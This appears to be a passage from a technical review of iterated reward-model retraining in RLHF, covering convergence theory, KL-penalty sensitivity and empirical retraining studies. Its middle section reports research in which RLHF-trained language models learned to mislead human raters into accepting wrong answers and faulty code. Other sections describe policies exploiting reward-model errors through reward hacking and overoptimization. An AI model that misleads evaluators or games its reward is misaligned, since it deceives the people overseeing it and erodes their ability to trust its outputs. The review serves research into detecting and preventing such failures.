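Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model and instead makes an assumption about how it affects outcomes. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. If h(x) is the prediction for video x and q(x) is its quality, the average watch time is

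a · q(x) + b · h(x)

The first term is a stable signal because it doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. Hardt refits by least squares with a penalty of δ · h(x)², so each round gives

new h = (a · q + b · h)/(1 + δ)

Retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + δ, and the limit is a · q/(1 + δ − b). A developer can therefore make retraining converge under any positive feedback, however strong, by choosing a large enough δ. With a = 1, b = 3 and δ = 6, retraining converges to q/4, and the distance to this limit is multiplied by 3/7 each round. At the limit, the model ranks videos by quality, even though its own influence is three times as strong as the signal.

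However, the predictions are too small in magnitude. At the limit, the average watch time is 1.75q, seven times the predicted value. A developer could use them to rank videos but not to estimate watch times. Without the penalty, the only stable model is −q/2, which predicts watch times correctly but ranks the videos in reverse order.

If only the ranking matters, one can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then converges to the direction of q for any positive a and any b of at least zero, unless the starting predictions point exactly opposite to q. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and q by at most b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 9, predictions that start at a right angle to q come within one degree of it after at most 45 rounds.

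The feedback must also be equally strong for every input. Suppose a = 1, and one video has a quality of 1 and no feedback, while another has a quality of 0.5 and b = 0.9. Without a penalty, their predictions converge to 1 and 5, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of δ = 1, they converge to 0.50 and about 0.45, so the better video ranks higher.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If 10% of each round's data is fresh text from a fixed source and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's difference from the source shrinks by 10% per round, or tenfold in about 22 rounds. If each round instead adds the same mix to a pool that keeps all earlier data, the difference after t rounds is proportional to t^(−0.1). If the pool starts with about one round's worth of data, shrinking the difference tenfold takes on the order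 of ten billion rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the average outcome for each input separately. Under these assumptions, deployment can change how often each input appears without changing the best fit, as long as no input disappears entirely. If the model is misspecified, the best fit does depend on these frequencies. In the earlier example about response length, a shift from short to long responses reversed the slope of the best-fitting reward model, even though people's preferences never changed.

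## Does RLHF meet the conditions for a stable reward model, and would a stable one be good?

The convergence theorem requires that the data not react too strongly to the reward model, and that the loss be smooth and have enough curvature. Wolf and colleagues check these conditions for iterated RLHF and conclude that the first generally fails, because PPO trains the policy inside the loop and a small change in the reward model can change the optimal policy a lot. This sensitivity is certainly present without a KL penalty, but with one it depends on the size of the coefficient β.

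### How far the policy moves when the rewards change

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that, without any penalty, when responses tie for the highest score, raising the score of one even slightly makes it the only optimal choice. A policy that always gave a different tied response then switches completely, and a policy that split its probability evenly among ten tied responses moves 90% of it. The highest attainable reward hardly changes, so a developer who watches only the reward would not notice the switch. Exact ties are common when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because many solutions reach the same answer. Reward models rarely produce exact ties but produce many near-ties.

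A KL penalty removes the jumps. Let r and r′ be the scores before and after a refit, and suppose that Δ = r′ − r lies between −δ and δ for every response. Now move gradually from the old scores to the new ones, using r + tΔ with t rising from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the exact optimal policy at each step. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

rate of change of π_t(y) = π_t(y) · (Δ(y) − average of Δ under π_t)/β

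The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It therefore grows at a rate of at most 1/(2β) times the average distance of Δ from its mean. That average is at most the standard deviation of Δ, which is at most δ for a quantity between −δ and δ. Over the whole path,

total variation between the old and new policy ≤ δ/(2β)

The reference policy π₀ does not appear in the bound. Xu proves the same bound for entropy regularization, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. For a sequence of decisions with discount factor η, the bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − η).

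Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀ and have equal scores, and refitting the reward model raises one score by 0.001. Only the difference between the scores matters, so this is the same as raising one by 0.0005 and lowering the other by 0.0005, which makes δ equal to 0.0005.

| β | Probability that moves | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
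| 0.001 | 23% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 250% |

The last row uses the coefficient from Wolf and colleagues, and the row above it uses the one from Bai and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the bound is uninformative once δ exceeds 0.0002, and the policy in the example does switch to a single response. A lead of 0.001 points means a 50.025% chance of being preferred. Even four million votes on this pair would leave a standard error of about 0.001 points, as large as the lead itself, so noise in the labels would determine which response the policy gives.

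Wolf and colleagues are therefore right about their own experiments, but the general statement is too strong. If the scores change smoothly with φ, the map through the exact optimum is Lipschitz for every positive β, with a constant that grows as 1/β.

PPO does not reach the exact optimum, so a run of limited length may react less to tiny differences in score. But Xu points out that PPO's sampling noise also perturbs the policy. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on three kinds of prompts, each with its own reward model. Slightly changing the safety reward model noticeably shifted the results on several safety and values benchmarks, and so did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. However, Xu trained only one model per setting, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the shift. The experiment also gives no estimate of the sensitivity, because Xu describes the reward change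 only as slight.

### A loss that flattens as the policy narrows

The curvature condition is harder to meet. The loss of a full neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not apply to it. The loss is convex for a linear head on a fixed embedding z, where the score is θᵀz, and it is also smooth if the embeddings and weights are bounded.

Even here, the Bradley-Terry loss for a single comparison curves only in the direction of z⁺ − z⁻. The theorem requires a curvature of at least γ in every direction for every data point, so all of the required curvature must come from regularization, such as a term (γ/2)‖θ‖² added to the loss.

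Many varied comparisons together do produce curvature in other directions. In the full formula for the Bayesian linear head, each comparison adds p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ to the curvature. *RewardUQ* simplifies this by leaving out the factor p(1 − p). That factor is at most 1/4, and the average squared difference between two independent responses is twice the variance. The average curvature per comparison along any feature is therefore at most half its variance among the policy's responses to the same prompt. When all responses share a feature, the comparisons contain no information about it.

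This can make a refit erase what the reward model learned from earlier data. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses contain an insult, that an insult lowers the true reward by 2 points, and that the responses are otherwise equally good. The reward model adds w points for an insult. In each round, the developer collects unlimited comparisons from the latest policy, fits w to these alone with γ = 0.001, and trains a new policy from π₀ with β = 0.2.

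| Round | Pairs with exactly one insult | Fitted w | Responses with an insult after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −1.94 | 0.0015% |
| 2 | 0.003% | −0.01 | 19% |
| 3 | 31% | −1.94 | 0.0015% |

The first reward model is nearly right. The policy trained on it produces so few insults that the next round has almost no data on them, so the regularization pulls w back to nearly zero and the next policy insults people again. This cycle repeats forever. A stable reward model exists at w ≈ −0.91, but retraining moves w away from it.

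Keeping the first round's comparisons prevents the relapse. In the second round, w is then about −1.89 and insults stay at 0.002%. Drawing a tenth of each round's pairs from π₀ also prevents it, with w settling at about −1.59 and insults at 0.009%. Raising β helps by making the policy less sensitive to the scores and keeping its responses varied. With β at 1, retraining on the latest data alone converges, but 4% of the responses still contain an insult. Continuing each round from the latest policy makes responses less varied, and Wolf and colleagues warn that this can cause entropy collapse, in which the policy has too little variety for later rounds to improve it.

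With a Bayesian linear head, the forgetting would appear as increased uncertainty about w. With 1,000 comparisons per round, this uncertainty rises from about 0.17 after the first round to 1.0 after the second. But a penalty based on it helps only if the embedding makes the penalty fall on insults. It does if the feature is 1 for an insult and 0 for a polite response, but if those values are reversed, the penalty falls on polite responses. Measuring the uncertainty relative to a typical response from the latest policy would put the penalty on insults under either coding.

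### How much optimization the theorem allows

Sensitivity and curvature together limit how far the policy can move while the theorem still guarantees convergence. Suppose that no embedding is longer than 1. If θ moves by a distance s, each score changes by at most s. The distribution of a response then moves by at most s/(2β), and that of a pair by at most s/β. The gradient of the loss for one comparison has a length of at most 2, so the average gradient changes by at most 4s/β. The refitted θ therefore moves by at most

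4s/(βγ)

This guarantees convergence if γ is above 4/β. But regularization this strong also keeps θ shorter than 2/γ, so the scores of two responses can differ by at most 4/γ, which is less than β. Training the policy can then change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), and the KL divergence stays below 0.125 nats, less than the 0.19 nats produced by choosing the better of two samples.

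A more careful calculation roughly doubles the limit, but the theorem still covers only loops that barely optimize the policy. Retraining can converge far outside this range, as in the example with β at 1 and γ at only 0.001, but a developer would have to run the loop to find out whether it does.

### What a developer would gain from stability

If a loop converges, the reward model is fitted to the same distribution that the next policy produces. Comparisons held out in one round stay valid in the next, all importance weights are 1, and labels can accumulate. The developer can then check the uncertainty estimate on the responses the policy produces, which none of the fixed benchmarks allows. The stable model's predictions can also match the outcomes that its own use produces, as in the coin example from Perdomo and colleagues.

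Regularization weakens this. At the stable point in the insult example, the reward model gives a polite response a 71% chance of being preferred to an insulting one, when the true figure is 88%. The developer could correct this underestimate with held-out comparisons, although only about one pair in 190 would contain exactly one insult.

Wolf and colleagues say that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized, since it is still the best fit for the data it produces. But the best-fitting model can still be wrong if the data don't compare different responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reward model overrates the worst response, C, by 6 points. With β at 0.1, the policy gives C essentially every time. Raters then compare C with itself and choose at random, and the reward model correctly predicts 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated on these pairs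 despite overrating C.

No refit can improve on this, because the loss on identical responses is log 2 whatever the scores are. A refit that starts from the old parameters leaves them unchanged, and one that starts from a new random head gives an arbitrary result. With regularization, the scores shrink to zero and the next policy is π₀ again. The policy still gives A or B about once in 100 billion responses, so unlimited data would reveal the error, but in practice the developer would have to add comparisons with responses that the policy almost never gives. Raters prefer A to C 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons of A with C would be enough.

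### When the raters are wrong

A more flexible reward model avoids some of these problems, but it can be stable and still reproduce the raters' mistakes. If some φ reproduces the raters' choices exactly, it is the best fit for every distribution of responses, so it is stable no matter how strongly the policy reacts to it. If raters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, this reward model does too, and every refit preserves the preference. More labels don't correct this, because they only reduce the epistemic uncertainty about what the raters prefer.

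Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can exploit such mistakes. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

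Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. To test whether the errors had become harder to spot, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted the wrong output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
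| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behavior. For programs, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with correctness (0.49). Their correlation with one another was 0.63. A reward model refitted to such verdicts would have learned to approve many of the same faulty programs, although Wen and colleagues ran only one round of training, without refitting.

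Xu interprets these results as a sudden jump from a truthful style to a persuasive one. But the experiment compares the models only before and after training, so it can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the story at all. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the correct answer, and the reward model could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

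Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original. When they removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The drop in the original setup may therefore partly reflect the older model or its prompts.

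Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, so the measured rise in wrong answers that people accepted still stands for the original models. They also did not rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the prompts, but they say in a companion post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there.

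In a reply printed in that post, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the task-specific reward model, arguing that real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper did not mention the restriction, and many readers took its setup for ordinary RLHF. The rerun suggests that the reward model's access to evidence matters a great deal. If raters have too little time or information to check an answer, collecting more of their judgments on the latest policy's responses would make the reward model reproduce their mistakes more closely. Giving raters the relevant passage, or a program's full test results, would change which reward model is stable.

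## What have experiments with retrained reward models found?

The theory's convergence guarantees mostly don't apply to RLHF, and even a stable reward model can be a bad one. Researchers have therefore retrained reward models for several rounds and measured the resulting policies. In some experiments, a gold model labels the latest policy's responses. In others, they refit the reward model without new labels, which takes far fewer resources.

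### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf and colleagues compared the main design choices using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulated human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and PPO trained the next policy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points and the penalty hardly restrained the policy. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

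| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward models | Latest, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Reference policy, latest policy, or a point in between | The reference policy worked best |

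In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Using all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained under every design.

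Pooling all rounds also increases the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 4,000. This could matter a great deal, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. But the runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly improved on the first round, so newer responses helped even with the same amount of data. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy would have shown how much of the total gain depended on new responses, but Wolf and colleagues did not do this.

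In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on up to 200,000 comparisons, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the raters. Their paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reports two versions of the training. The first took all its comparisons from responses by the reference policy. The second collected 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy, and after each batch it refitted the reward model on all the data so far and retrained the policy from the reference. With the same number of labels, the second version had a much higher win rate. Bai and colleagues (2022) had found the same effect with human raters. They trained two policies on datasets of equal size, and the one whose data included responses from newer policies did better.

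The gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment could have faded even if the loop was not close to a stable reward model. Under the √(log M) rule of Aouad and colleagues, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000, then 3,000, then 4,000 would raise the best attainable gold reward by about 5%, then 3%, then 2%, so gains would shrink even if the new comparisons were no better than the old ones. Testing for convergence would require measuring how much successive reward models differ on the same responses.

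Pooling can also be slow to remove a fault. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used the same design for five rounds and tracked how often the responses showed a particular bias. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed only in the fifth, when the policy's win rate also improved less. Stopping after three rounds, when the gains faded for Wolf and colleagues, would have left the bias almost uncorrected.

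### Restarting the policy

Starting each round from the latest policy saves computation but preserves that policy's faults. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the reference policy and used the same kind of data improved every round. They also tried starting each round with weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. The average gold reward then improved from round to round, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

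The best versions in the Google DeepMind experiment, however, never restart the policy. Asghari and colleagues update both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. The difference is probably due to how far the policy moves between refits. A policy that trains for 6,000 steps against one reward model has much more time to exploit that model's errors than a policy whose reward model changes after every batch.

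Frequent refitting alone did not stop the win rate of earlier online methods from eventually collapsing. Asghari and colleagues avoided this collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, but they don't explain why it works. If every training response were a random sample from the current policy, the constant would not change the average update. Its effect may therefore depend on their training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses.

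### Keeping the old reward models

A developer can keep the earlier reward models and combine their scores instead of pooling comparisons. With 70-million-parameter models, Wolf and colleagues found no clear advantage over using only the latest reward model. With 160 million parameters, taking either the average or the lowest score worked much better than using only the latest model, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooling all the data.

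The earlier example about response length shows how an old reward model can help. The first reward model adds a point per hundred words, and the second subtracts one. Using only the second would send the policy back to 100 words, and averaging the two would give every length the same score. But if both models score a 250-word response at zero, the lower of their scores is highest at 200 and 300 words, which are the best lengths.

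This works only because of where the zero points are. If both models instead gave zero to an empty response, the second model's score would always be lower, and the policy would again write 100 words. The zero points are arbitrary, but the rule Wolf and colleagues describe takes the minimum of the raw scores. Aligning the scores on a common set of responses first might make the rule more reliable.

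### The gap opens again

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for training, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to mean zero and variance one, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical.

In every round, the MMD first fell as the policy approached the reward model's training responses, then rose at high KL divergence, most quickly in the first round. One would expect this if each refit only extends the region where the reward model is accurate, because the next policy starts from the reference, passes through this region and can then leave it.

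The MMD ignores which response received which score. If three responses have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1 and proxy scores of 1, 0 and −1, the two distributions are identical even though the proxy ranks the responses in reverse order. Using only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but pooling all comparisons gave better policies. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is safe to optimize.

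### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reuse the old ones. Their method refits the reward model after every 100,000 training responses, giving each old comparison the weight

w = π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) / (π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x))

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and π is the current policy. With enough data, these weights correct the inconsistency described earlier. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of π₀, and resets PPO's optimizer and value function (its estimate of the expected reward).

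They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat answers, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as both labeler and judge. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to the reference response in the dataset.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
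| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and the others are single runs. Ordinary training means PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which used GRPO. The gains on summaries are large, and a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge showed a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. Extending the method to five rounds on one seed raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.9%, with little change in the last round.

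### How much the weights contribute

The weights in these language-model experiments were almost equal. As the exp(KL) cost of reweighting suggests, the exact weights would have put nearly all the emphasis on a handful of comparisons. To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w with

(w / (α + (1 − α) · w))^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001

If α were 1, a pair that became 200 nats more likely would count 1.22 times as much as before. With α at 0.9, no pair can count more than 1.002 times as much, however likely it becomes, and a pair that became 200 nats less likely counts 0.82 times as much. If the weights were spread evenly between 0.82 and 1, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the full dataset, so the refit would be very close to an ordinary one.

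Ackermann and colleagues say that with responses of 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 roughly amounts to a geometric mean of the per-token ratios. A geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009, so their weights are considerably flatter than that. The consistency proof applies only to the exact weights, which they used in the two-dimensional experiment described earlier, where three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

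The ablation, in which they added parts of the method separately, used the 1-billion-parameter model and a single seed:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points may come from the reweighting, chance, or both, since this model's win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between seeds. The ablation runs may vary less if they share a starting model, but the ablation used only one seed, which is too few to measure how much less.

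Changing the exponent tests the weights more directly. These runs used α = 1 and two rounds, and PPO's win rate was 64.4%:

| η | Weight of a pair that is 200 nats less likely | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.82 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.55 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 72.2% |

The win rate shows no trend as the weights go from nearly equal to extremely unequal. There is no run with η = 0, which would refit the reward model with equal weights. If that run also reached a win rate of about 74%, the gain would not come from correcting for the policy's shift. If the correction matters, refitting more often should help, but refitting after 25,000 or 50,000 responses gave worse policies than refitting after 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because PPO's value function needs time to recover after each reset.

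An ordinary refit could help for a different reason. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for its reward model rᵢ, and the KL penalty is measured from the previous policy. Each round then multiplies the previous policy by exp(rᵢ/β), so after m rounds

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp((r₁ + … + r_m)/β)

This is also the optimal policy for the average of the m reward models with a KL coefficient of β/m. The method therefore behaves somewhat like an ensemble, even if the refits differ only in random seed. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the refits share, and the weaker penalty lets the policy exploit them more.

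### Moving the reference without refitting

A follow-up study suggests that the reweighting is even less important. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) used the same summarization task and repeatedly moved the KL reference while keeping one reward model.

| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with a moving reference |
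|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, this is higher than the 73.6% that the 2025 method reached with refitting. The comparison is rough because the later study used GRPO and tuned β separately for each method. Tuning probably matters a lot. The 2025 experiments did not tune β for Pythia 2.8B, and PPO reached only 47.3%, so some of the 28-point gain at that size may reflect a weak baseline.

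The path that training takes seems to matter, as well as the optimum. With a fixed reward model, moving the reference leads to the same optimum as lowering β, but in both studies, lowering β from the start did not match the moving reference. In the 2026 study, lowering β in stages helped but did not match the moving reference either.

The 2026 paper's explanation is that long training within each stage leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient shrank late in each stage, and so did the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses, which the gold model labeled. Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flatness and reward accuracy, but only for continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and they warn that a reward model can still be wrong in a flat region.

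A moving reference did not help everywhere. With a 3-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, it won 49.2% of comparisons, while a fixed reference won 52.8%. The two were about equal for smaller policies. The 2025 method also gained only about 3 points on chat. The method's large gains on summaries may therefore come mainly from a change that suits summarization.

### Labels from the models themselves

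Some methods create new comparisons without human annotators. One, RLP-SPG, draws ten responses to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has enough members, the method takes a preferred response from it and a rejected response from another group. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation for their 2025 experiments. Refitting the reward model on these labels gave a win rate of 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B, below the 62.9% of PPO without any refit. It was also worse than PPO for Qwen on both tasks.

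A method like this rewards whatever the policy says most often. If training has led the policy to make the same mistake in most of its responses, the new labels will favor the mistake. The labels contain no outside information about whether people like the policy's new responses.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model during policy training, using the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores. One of its baselines labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this baseline would label C, the worst response, as the winner whenever it appeared, which would strengthen the error. The paper's own method is more elaborate, but the paper tests the reward model on six fixed benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the scores became more accurate on responses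 that the policy had learned to exploit.

### What developers do

At Anthropic in 2022, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons and retrained their reward model and policy about once a week. They pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy each time. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results with the same combination. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also collected comparisons of its latest models' responses and retrained its reward models on them. For Llama 3 in 2024, it used several rounds of selecting the best responses, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

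Reports from 2025 suggest that developers rely less on the KL penalty when programs can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for such tasks, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. A reward computed by a program doesn't need refitting, so these reports provide little evidence about how developers now maintain reward models for helpfulness or tone.

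The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that frequently refitting the reward model could save many labels. Asghari and colleagues used uncertainty to choose comparisons and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons from the reference policy. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this relies on extrapolating the curve for ordinary training from 200,000 labels to a billion, so the tenfold saving is much better supported.

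### Uncertainty after a refit

Of these experiments, only the one by Asghari and colleagues refits an uncertainty estimate along with the reward model. The estimate comes from an ensemble of 100 heads on a shared language model. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selects for labeling the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences vary most. All 100 heads then train on that label. The method thus uses uncertainty to choose which responses to label, whereas a penalty would steer the policy away from uncertain responses.

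The version that chose pairs this way did better than the one that chose them at random, so the estimate must contain useful information. Gleave and Irving had found no such benefit in 2022, but their comparisons came from existing summaries, whereas Asghari and colleagues estimated uncertainty about responses that the current policy is likely to give. Asghari and colleagues do not report whether the variation among the heads was larger where the reward model was wrong, or whether its size was right. The method would also not prioritize labels for pairs on which all the heads share an error.

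None of the retraining studies reports checking the calibration of an uncertainty estimate after each refit, although most had the data to do so. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated rater that gives an exact preference probability for any pair, which they could have compared with the spread of the 100 predictions. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies on 2,000 instructions at 20 points in every round. With the gold scores for those responses, they could have tested whether the reward models from different rounds disagreed most where their average score was too high.

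With human raters, the check would need no extra labels. The comparisons collected at the start of each round contain responses from a policy trained against the previous reward model, so the developer can use them to test that reward model and its uncertainty estimate before adding the comparisons to the training data. As in the test proposed earlier, some pairs should also include a response from the reference policy.

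## Can the policy's outputs steer the retraining of its reward model?

The latest policy's responses determine which comparisons raters see, and therefore which reward model errors the next refit can correct. Retraining schemes usually ignore this influence. They train the policy as if the reward model would stay fixed, then refit the reward model as if the policy had not affected the comparisons. In May 2026, Gauthier and colleagues derived the term this omits and showed that repeated retraining can settle on bad responses even when every label is correct.

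### A game between the policy and the reward model

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first, knowing how the other (the follower) will respond. Here the leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model. For each θ, refitting gives φ\*(θ), the best fit to that policy's responses. The leader's objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)), where J = (expected score) − β · KL

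Changing θ changes both the responses and the refitted reward model that scores them, so the gradient has two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the standard policy gradient, which PPO estimates while φ stays fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the parameter-steering term. It measures how a change in the policy changes the refitted reward model and, through it, the policy's scores.

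They rewrite this term as a bonus or deduction for each response. The influence I(x, y) is the change in φ\* when the training data contain slightly more of response y. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that response and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the score with respect to φ over the policy's responses. Following the full gradient then amounts to ordinary training on an effective reward:

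r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

Suppose a reward model can't distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones and gives them all the same score, w. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, and 30% of the policy's explanations are correct, so fitting w to the true rewards by least squares gives 0.3. The standard gradient doesn't favor correct explanations, because all explanations get the same score. But one more correct explanation raises the fitted w in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and one more incorrect explanation lowers it in proportion to 0.3. Adding these effects to the score gives an effective reward of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for a correct explanation and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for an incorrect one, the same as their true rewards.

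More generally, a least-squares fit with a free intercept makes the average score on the policy's responses equal their average true reward, so F is the true objective even if the reward model is otherwise crude. This argument fails for pairwise comparisons, which don't fix the zero point of the scores, so F would count a rise in every score as a gain. The "true" reward is also only what the labels record. If raters prefer confident wrong answers, the full gradient favors those too.

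### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, retraining can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, the reward model is refitted on those responses, and the repeated cycle can end far from what people want.

The simplest experiment replaces each response with a vector y of 50 numbers, of which only three matter. The true reward is 10 · exp(−0.3 · distance²), where distance is measured from a target with 2 in the three relevant positions and 0 elsewhere. The reward model is linear. It scores y as w · y, and its weights w start roughly right, plus some noise. A penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² stands in for the KL penalty. Over 300 rounds of ordinary retraining, the policy made the 47 irrelevant numbers increasingly large, and the true reward fell.

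Gauthier and colleagues exactly solve a version that shows why refitting doesn't help. If the policy fully optimizes its score each round, it outputs y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. A gradient step on the squared error at y can move w only along y. Refitting therefore changes the length of w but never its direction, so the initial noise in the weights stays in the same proportion.

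Under some conditions on the step size and starting point, the loop converges to a single response. With the experiment's settings and noise of the expected size, that response has a true reward of about 3.9, whereas a policy that followed the full gradient would reach almost 10. At the stable point, the reward model's score for the response equals its true reward, apart from a tiny effect of weight decay. A calibration check on the policy's own output would therefore miss the error, which is in the scores of all the responses that the policy doesn't give.

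When labels are accurate, refitting the reward model lowers the score of an overrated response once it appears in the data, so Gauthier and colleagues go too far in describing the feedback as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. But as they explain in their appendix, the policy may by then have moved to another region where the reward model is wrong. In the linear case, the correction is too narrow to change the direction in which the policy moves.

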